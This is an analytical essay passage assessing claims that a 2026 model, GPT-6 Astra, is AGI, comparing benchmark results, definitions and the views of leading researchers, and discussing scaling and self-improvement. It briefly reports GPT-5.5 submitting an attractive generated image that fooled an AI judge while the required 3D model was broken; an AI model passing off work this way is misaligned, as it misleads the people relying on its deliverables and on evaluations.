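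Chen and colleagues respond to concerns about models' errors by saying that people have false memories and biases too. A commenter at Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which parts of an answer are uncertain. Artificial Analysis has a knowledge test that measures hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for the previous model, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a large improvement, but we would expect a professor to bluff far less often.

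### From prime numbers to spreadsheets

The mathematics is the most impressive part of the evidence. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. OpenAI reports that Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240 and that Astra then helped reduce it to 186. In a bound on unusually large gaps, Astra also improved a term that nobody had been able to improve for over 80 years. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

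These results make it hard to argue that language models only recombine what they have read, since nobody had written the proofs before. They are weaker evidence of generality because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assumptions about other types. The paper also argues that bizarre errors alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offers to eat his hat if there are no "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures probably exist, but by the reasoning in *Strange Intelligence* they might not show that Astra lacks general intelligence.

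Results across different kinds of work are more informative. OpenAI gives these scores for Astra and the model it replaced:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional workflows) | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% |

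The OSWorld figures cover only tasks that work offline, and they include partial credit. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while its predecessor took about 75, so its lead is bigger than it appears from the scores alone.

Partial credit makes a big difference in this sort of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, gives Astra a score of 73.1% but a pass rate of 42.6%. The score presumably includes credit for unfinished tasks. If the letting firm's assistant got three-quarters of a tenancy file right, someone would still have to check the whole file to find the errors.

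Astra also doesn't stand out from its rivals, as the first AGI presumably should. TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra is much better than its predecessor at some things, but on this index the gains came with losses elsewhere, including in banking support and scientific programming. If Astra is AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 was not. This is a bigger problem for Huang's view, in which one product marks the arrival of AGI, than for Brockman's, since he says the threshold may have come a model earlier.

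### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI can do from start to finish. Most of its 240 projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the deliverable a professional produced. The projects range from data analysis to animation, architecture and game development. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

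An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. A human judge then compares that with the professional's and gives it one of three grades:

- 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work
- 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version and a reasonable client would accept it
- 3 if it also exceeds the professional's version in overall quality

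The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3, so matching the professional counts as success, and a nearly finished project adds nothing to the rate. Three people judge each deliverable and the majority decides, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item on the checklist for a design project and still produce something that looked amateurish.

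In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on about six of 240 projects (2.5%). The usual faults were poor quality, missing pieces and broken files, and sometimes a house's design changed between views. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or roughly a hundred projects.

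Better harnesses contributed to the rise. At first each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications. It also added a critic, another agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. A firm that wants the work done has no reason to care whether the improvement came from the model or the harness, but the earlier figures understate what the models of 2025 could have done with a better harness.

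The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human judges. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it, a kind of computer use that agents were still bad at.

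### Long jobs and vague ones

The scores so far suggest that models do worse as tasks get longer and their goals get vaguer. Astra solves nearly all FrontierMath problems, which have definite answers, but fails much more often on professional workflows, which have many steps and several ways to go wrong.

Length is a poor explanation for models' failures, at least on freelance projects. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. This doesn't fit forecasts based on time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

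Vagueness is a better-supported explanation, though nobody has isolated its effect. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. Somebody has already talked to the client, worked out what the client wants and collected the files. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that needs direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, as well as physical work and anything whose results take months to judge. In the letting firm, much of the job is finding out from a cross tenant what is broken. Epoch AI's trial with its own work, in which no model met its standard for an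 employee, is also consistent with this explanation.

### One system or several

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The society, an organisation for AGI research, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (making coffee in a stranger's kitchen), learning new video games, driving, and holding down ordinary jobs. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions.

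A missing test does not count as a failure. Chen and colleagues would add that general intelligence has no sharp threshold in people either, and that we recognise it from accumulated evidence. But another of the society's points is harder to answer. The model that produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was not Astra, and when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

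The freelance work has the same problem. Astra, which produced the prime-number results, scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table, half of Fable 5.2's score. A list of everything that AI can now do therefore describes a system that doesn't exist. The argument that no human masters every domain further weakens the claim that AGI is already here, because it compares AI with an individual person, so the evidence should come from a single system. Someone could reasonably reply that a company can already put several models behind one harness and call the result one system, but that combination, which would not be Astra, would need its own test.

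Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, saying that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus helped to write the definition based on ten abilities, then switched to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence. Completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality under the terms of the bet. Forrester has a point, because a test that hardly any human could pass doesn't measure human-level breadth. But this doesn't support Huang's claim, since he still hadn't said what he meant by AGI.

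### Which definitions the claim meets

The claim that AGI is already here is strongest under Chen and colleagues' definition, in which general intelligence means the broad competence of an individual person, excluding bodily skills and lasting memory. By that definition, the leading models have general intelligence, and in some subjects they far exceed a person's competence.

It is less clear whether current models reach "Competent AGI", which *Levels of AGI* sets at the level of the median skilled adult. A system as good as the median freelancer should equal or beat the professional's work about half the time. Fable 5.2 does so 41.3% of the time, so it is close to the required level on freelance work, and it is above that level in mathematics. Astra, the model that prompted the declarations, is further away. Competent AGI also includes lasting learning, and whether Brockman's scratchpad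 is good enough for that depends on how useful notes remain over months of work.

Under the definition that Marcus signed, a lot depends on whether the scratchpad gets any credit as long-term memory. For Chollet's definition, the closest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's result varied greatly with the harness. The foundation that runs the benchmark called the model meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

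The claim fails most clearly under the economic test in OpenAI's charter. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, tells Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by the company's definitions, though she also doubts that economic value should set the threshold. On the index's remote freelance projects, which exclude client contact and physical labour, Astra equals or beats the professional about one time in five. To meet the charter's test, it would have to do better than people at most paid work, including much that the index leaves out.

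## The view that current architectures will lead to AGI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I don't believe we're basically at AGI" in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. But he thought existing methods might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that can match Nobel laureates. His hunch, at about even odds, was that this would take one to three years.

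Different people defend different parts of the argument, which as a whole runs roughly like this:

1. Software can turn any digital data into a sequence, and a transformer can process any sequence.
2. A model that writes good code can write its own tools, its own harness and the code that trains its successor.
3. More computation, data and reinforcement learning will go on making models better.
4. So the gaps that remain between language models and AGI are engineering problems.

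Any-format input depends on the first premise and self-modification on the second. Richard Socher, who runs You.com and was starting another company to build self-improving AI, summarized the second premise as "AI is code, and AI can code", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because there could be a gap that neither more training nor better code would close. Some defenders of the view expect more of the same training to be enough. Others expect to add parts for memory and perception, or expect AI systems that do research to find whatever is still missing.

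### More of the same training

Amodei's confidence in continued gains goes back to a memo he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques matter very little next to a few basic inputs, chiefly the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He says that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as pretraining, over a wide variety of tasks. Scores rise with the logarithm of training:

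score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(training)

Each tenfold increase in training therefore adds the same b points.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by about 11.

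Without the factor for algorithms, growth would be less than fourfold a year, so much of what people call scaling consists of researchers finding better methods. Most of these are small improvements that add up, but the need for them is a problem for the view that scale alone is enough. Genewein and colleagues also expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. Growth would then depend on data from simulations or from the models themselves, and naively training on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

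Patel put an objection to Amodei that he loosely attributes to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need separate practice environments for Excel and web browsers, so perhaps the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the environments aren't meant to teach every skill. GPT-1 trained mostly on fiction and generalised poorly, but after training on a broad sample of the internet, GPT-2 could roughly continue a list of house sizes and prices, although it had never seen that exact task. He expects broad reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way. He admits that people learn from far fewer words than the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but suggests that pretraining also does some of what evolution did for humans.

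That leaves what an employee learns over months in the job. Amodei thinks the context window may cover much of it, since a million tokens is already days or weeks of reading for a person, and he calls longer windows an engineering problem. This seems to work in programming, where a model can read the whole codebase instead of spending six months getting to know it. Patel answered that a codebase is unusual because it records so much of the job. His video editors learn his taste over many months, and he has no written record of it. The letting firm's work is probably closer to the video editors' work. Its leases are on disk, but it may have no record of which landlord expects a phone call before any repair.

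Amodei said only that learning in training and in context "may just be enough", and Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway. He also had some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's approach, in which the weights stay frozen after training, is insufficient for AGI even with tools and retrieval. Few people, then, defend the strict claim that scale alone is enough.

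### Adding the missing parts

Khoja and Hiscott make the most detailed case for adding parts in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They estimated how large an advance would be needed for each of the abilities on which GPT-5 lost the most points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which Khoja co-wrote. An advance could be business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift comparable to the transformer. They concluded that long-term memory storage needs a standard breakthrough, business-as-usual engineering will probably be enough for everything else, and nothing is likely to need a paradigm shift.

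| Ability | Points GPT-5 lacked | Evidence in 2025 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | 70.8% on a set of spatial tasks (people: 88.9%) | Astra operates a computer somewhat better than its predecessor (72.6%, up from 65.7%) |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Top models did 15 to 40 points worse on puzzles in images than in text | Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
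| Auditory processing | 4 | A startup's voice models beat those of the largest laboratories | Agents still can't reliably transcribe music |
| Speed | 7 | Slow at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Astra takes about 40 minutes per simulated computer task, down from 75 |
| Working memory | 6 | 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, below the human average | Astra retrieves the right reply from very long conversations 96.3% of the time, up from 73.8% |
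| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of factual questions | Astra's hallucination rate on another test is 51%, down from 92% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Nothing lasts beyond the session | Agents keep notes, but the weights still don't change in use |

The figures for the two years come from different tests, so they are better evidence that a gap has narrowed than of how much of it remains. Reasoning and speed have clearly improved. The gain in working memory is in text, which models already handled well, whereas the points they had missed were for images and sound.

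Some of Khoja and Hiscott's estimates have better support than others. They expect ordinary engineering to solve hallucinations because Anthropic's models already hallucinated much less than OpenAI's. That is sensible, since other laboratories can probably match what one has done. Their optimism about intuitive physics has much weaker support. The best models could barely beat chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, and the argument is essentially that general progress tends to improve every ability. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still described physical understanding as something to be achieved, telling Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world".

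The memory estimate matters most because closing every other gap would raise the total only to 90%. Khoja gives even odds that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, which would require the breakthrough. In January 2026, Hassabis said that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). A month later, Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

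Genewein and colleagues also think today's methods may develop into AGI fairly smoothly, "perhaps more through the addition of components" than through replacement, though they don't rule out that some faults will require major changes. A more optimistic claim is that current models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right harness. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that building the right harness is a big part of the problem anyway.

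Hassabis only partly shares this view. He is sure that large foundation models (the broad class that includes language models) will be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they will be the only one. In January he leaned towards thinking that one or two more big innovations would be needed. By the middle of the year he put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at roughly 50%, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

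### If a big idea is missing

A common objection is that language models can't become AGI without a new paradigm, and that AGI is therefore a long way off. Scott Alexander attacks the "therefore" in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait for something grows with the time since it last happened. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, one standard form of the rule is:

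P(next one within t years) = t / (t + a)

Setting a to the transformer's age of nine years gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as important as the transformer, and the wait would be longer if AGI needed two such advances in succession. Alexander thinks the formula overestimates the wait, because there are far more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. He adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the data centres now exist. These arguments don't establish when AGI will arrive, but they do show that "AGI is decades away" doesn't follow from "a new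 paradigm is necessary" and needs its own evidence.

Alexander also predicts that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. That already looks wrong, since the publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. This doesn't undermine Alexander's conclusion, because an earlier search should, if anything, produce a new paradigm sooner.

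Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in about March 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture to find that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on recurrent networks. He also suggested using AI to help look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus treats the bet as a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. It may be one, but Altman could believe that a better architecture exists without believing that AGI requires it.

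OpenAI's plans fit that suggestion. Altman has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher", Axios reports, and in July 2026 an OpenAI researcher rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research, according to The Information. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, says in Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning by itself, because a scaled-up model might invent a solution "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to get outside the paradigm that produced them. That worry is fair, since helping with experiments on known designs is very different from inventing a successor to the transformer.

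Hassabis, who had put the chance that an idea is still missing at about half, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His estimates are consistent only if missing ideas can be found quickly.

### From taking in data to understanding it

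The first premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. A minute of uncompressed sound at CD quality contains about 2.6 million samples per channel, which is more than a million-token window could hold at one token per sample. Engineers therefore use a method suited to sound to compress it before the transformer processes it. A new kind of data may need its own method, in which case the system can't accept every format without further engineering.

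Even when a model can accept the data, it may not use it well. The puzzles in the table are an example, because the images and the text described the same problems and the models accepted both. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the remaining weakness is in perception. They mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic and saw performance fall sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

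Good predictions don't guarantee understanding either, although training on sequences can produce a sound model of what the sequences describe. Researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever showing it the board, and it developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, but its internal map contained nonsensical routes.

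Genewein and colleagues raise a related problem, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems train mainly on human abstractions, such as words, and may be poor at forming new concepts from raw data. If a letting firm installed boilers that report an unlabelled stream of numbers, the assistant could read every number and still not know which one indicated a leak. It would need examples, an explanation or a chance to experiment.

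### From editing to improving

An assistant allowed to rewrite its own code can make itself worse as easily as better. Socher qualifies his slogan by saying that one has to close the loop "in a correct way", and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty.

The hardest part of self-improvement can be finding out whether a change helped. If the letting firm's assistant rewrites its filing tool, it can test the new version on a thousand leases people have already filed. If it changes how it handles complaints, the effect may take a year to appear, and tenants who leave don't always say why. In Axios, Hassabis similarly contrasts the real world with the games DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, such as chess, where a program can easily check a move. Genewein and colleagues list this "evaluation problem" among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.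 Without feedback that grows as fast as the system's abilities, self-improvement could stall or degenerate.

Even a real improvement may not lead to many more. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the feedback at most doubles the original gain. If each improvement makes possible a larger one, growth accelerates until something else limits it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both cases. In its scenario with weak feedback, AGI arrives after about 21 years, 2.7 years sooner than with no feedback. With very strong feedback, it arrives after 4.5 years. These dates follow from illustrative assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they differ because of the strength of the feedback, which the second premise doesn't specify. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding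 up the work by 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

The laboratories evidently think recursive self-improvement is worth attempting. "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," Hassabis said in May 2026, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

### How much can change before it is a new architecture?

If AGI turns out to be a transformer with a memory that rewrites part of its weights every night, both those who expected current architectures to lead to AGI and those who didn't could claim to have been right. Genewein and colleagues try to distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts", such as completely new architectures or ways of training.

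It is hard to separate evolutions of the current paradigm from departures from it. They count continual learning as an evolution, although it could mean giving up frozen weights, which are part of how they describe the current paradigm. They also discuss Mamba, which does not use attention, among the evolutions. Part of their criterion is that an evolution already has a large and active research community, and by that standard a radical idea becomes an evolution once enough people work on it. This is useful for forecasting but has little to do with how the system works.

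Leading models already differ somewhat from the 2017 transformer. Over 60% of those released in 2025 use a mixture of experts, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Some commercial models also combine attention with state-space layers, such as Mamba. Most people would still call these models language models.

Alexander suggests picturing AI systems as a family tree and asking how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. Of the sceptics, he reads Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as expecting the first AGI to use deep learning without being a language model, and Marcus as expecting it to combine deep learning with something else. Both disagree with Amodei, but the AGI LeCun expects is more closely related to current chatbots than the phrase "dead end" implies.

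A more practical test is whether a laboratory could build AGI by extending its existing models or would have to start again. The transformer with a nightly memory would be an extension. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, is trying to build a kind of system that would require starting again, because it would learn entirely from its own experience, without human data.

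This test also shows that the claim that current architectures will "lead to" AGI is ambiguous. If a language model invented a completely different design that became AGI, current architectures would have led to it, but LeCun would still have been right that language models themselves would never become AGI.

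## The view that something essential is missing

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and Demis Hassabis all doubt that more training of today's language models will be enough for AGI, though Hassabis doubts it much less than the others. They disagree about what is missing, so a result that answers one person's objection may not answer the others. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world works by watching it, Sutton wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions, and Marcus wants systems that apply rules reliably to new cases.

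### Predicting the world instead of the text

Next-token prediction works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every entry a probability. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that video is different because even a frame of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10^24,082 possible versions, too many for any model to list a probability for each.

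Developers can cut the frame into patches and predict those one at a time, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because most of the detail in the next frame isn't in the earlier ones. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what is on the next shelf. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says a system trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. He wants the system to learn a simplified description of the scene and predict that instead, much as physicists use the gas laws to predict pressure without tracking individual molecules.

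He also wants such a model for planning. A world model in his sense predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action:

s(t+1) = M(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state, a is the action and M is the model. To plan, the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. If water is coming through the ceiling of flat 14, the system could predict the effect of closing each valve in the building, even if nobody had trained it on leaks.

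LeCun says that a "pure" language model does no such search, though he grants that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. Leading models also reason at length and can test code by running it. His objection is therefore strongest for problems where the model can't test its answer by running code.

LeCun's evidence is that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere a person could, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. This is good evidence about machines' abilities in the physical world but weaker evidence about AGI, since most of the definitions don't require a body, and Astra improved the bounds on prime gaps although it can't do physical chores. LeCun also has to claim that ordinary mental work depends on physical understanding. Some of it does. For example, an agent at the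 letting firm has to judge from a tenant's photograph whether a damp patch is condensation or a leak.

His main claim has not changed. In April 2026 he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In Seoul in October he again said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). Later that month he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which they claimed that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*).

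LeCun now concedes more about language models than he once did, though. In May 2024 he said that they had "a very limited understanding of logic", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Meta AI Chief*. By October 2026 he accepted that their method does very well in programming and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Outside those fields, he said on the same day, AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated (quoted in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

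### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that trains a language model with what a small child takes in by sight. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version:

- Text: 10¹³ tokens × about 2 bytes per token = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is 58 times larger, which LeCun rounds to 50. In July 2026 he instead put both all the text on the internet and the data a four-year-old has seen at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The text figure had grown, but the child's had also fallen by a factor of ten, as it would if each nerve fibre carried one byte per second instead of ten.

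Other estimates put the flow through the optic nerves at between 1 and 10 megabits per second. At those rates the child's total is between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, which is less than the text. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical (text is repetitive too, but less so). LeCun regards this redundancy as an advantage, since it gives a learner many chances to find the same regularity. His argument can therefore hold even if the child receives less data, as long as video contains things text leaves out, such as how a bottle falls.

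Blindness is a harder problem for the argument, because a child blind from birth receives none of this data through the eyes and still develops general intelligence. LeCun could reply that the child learns about the world by touching things, listening and moving around. That seems right, but it makes acting on the world, which is Sutton's subject, more important than the number of bytes.

### Learning from what happens

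People who favour scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argues that methods using more computation keep outperforming methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats it as the clearest statement of their case. But Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of the lesson, because they get their knowledge from what people have written and learn to predict what a person would say next. An agent that learns from experience finds out what actually happens and can correct itself when it was wrong.

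Sutton and David Silver argued in 2025 that a system without interaction cannot learn anything beyond what people already know. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) includes this among the main concerns about current AI. As a claim about language models, it has proved false, because OpenAI's models found proofs that nobody knew. But those models improved in a way quite close to what Sutton recommends. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is learning from consequences, in a small artificial world where a proof either passes the check or doesn't. He wants systems to keep learning in the real world, throughout their use.

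Dupoux and colleagues describe the way models are now trained as outsourced learning, because engineers collect the data, choose a training method for each stage, and decide when the model needs retraining. Real situations keep changing and always include cases that the training data missed, so enlarging the training set can't fully solve the problem. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller switches between them.

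Learning by observation and learning by action each make up for a weakness in the other. An assistant that only observed the letting firm's records might notice that flats with dehumidifiers have more mould, and recommend removing the dehumidifiers. Trying this in two or three flats would quickly show whether the dehumidifiers were causing the mould. Learning only by action is far too slow when there are too many possible actions. A body has roughly 200 to 300 independent movements, and even three settings for each of 200 movements give about 10⁹⁵ combinations, so the learner needs observation to narrow the search. For now this is a research plan, notable mainly because LeCun, who usually stresses observation, has backed a design that gives action an equal role.

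### Rules that hold outside the examples

Marcus's objection dates back to the 1990s, long before today's language models. In one of his early examples, a simple neural network was trained to copy binary numbers but saw only even ones, such as 0110 and 1010. When given 1111, it typically output 1110. The network had copied every training example correctly without learning the general rule, because all the examples ended in 0 and the part of the network responsible for the last digit had learned to output 0.

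He thinks language models have the same fault on a much larger scale, so they do well where the training data is dense and become unpredictable elsewhere. Scienceline gives two examples of this kind of failure. Raphaël Millière and his colleagues asked an image model for a bicycle riding a pelican, and it kept drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, while a seven-year-old drew the right picture at once. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Tesla drivers whose cars braked at a billboard, apparently because it showed a police officer holding a stop sign. Neither example tests a leading language model, and a single odd failure is little evidence of how common such failures are.

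ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because its puzzles are new to the player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it made up as it went along. Marcus calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), since he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic models of the world.

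It does vindicate Marcus about the value of symbols. But he also thought that language models would need help to get them. If ordinary training was enough to produce these rules, a language model could acquire the missing ingredient by itself. As he complains, OpenAI has disclosed too little about the system to tell whether training was enough.

He says the key question is how robust the ability is. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes Astra chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. A person would also do worse if someone kept taking away their working, but this is a large drop for a change in how much earlier work the model keeps.

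Marcus's central objection has not changed. In November, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that language models are unreliable and poor at following instructions. In December, he told a conference in Dubai that they lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

### How many examples it takes

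Millière also names data efficiency as one of the big things AI may lack. On a generous estimate, a child hears about a million words a month, or 240 million by age 20. LeCun's figure of 10¹³ tokens of training text is about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 30,000 times as many.

The comparison is unfair to language models in one respect, because the young person has had other sources of information. The teenager in LeCun's example learns to drive in a few hours only after sixteen years of watching things move, though it is less clear how those years would help someone learn contract law.

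The small size of the human genome is a problem for Amodei's answer that pretraining also does some of what evolution did. The genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the training text. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything close to that much information, but it could have passed down an excellent way of learning, which is what the critics say language models lack.

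But the objection has become narrower. A trained model can learn very quickly within its context window, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, though learning that goes into the weights is still inefficient. This may not matter much for common knowledge, since a company pays for the training once and millions of people use the result. It matters more for things that only one firm knows. The letting firm might have a dozen examples of how a particular landlord likes to hear bad news, and no way to get a million more.

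François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence puts efficiency first, once said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This claim can't be tested, though OpenAI later produced the model that came closest to solving his foundation's own benchmark.

### Consistency over a long job

Hassabis names three gaps: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He is by far the closest of the four critics to the optimists, and his estimates moved closer to theirs during 2026.

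Planning and consistency may be partly the same problem. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability

pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step job 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step raises that to 90%. Errors so rare that a user would hardly notice them in conversation can therefore ruin most long jobs.

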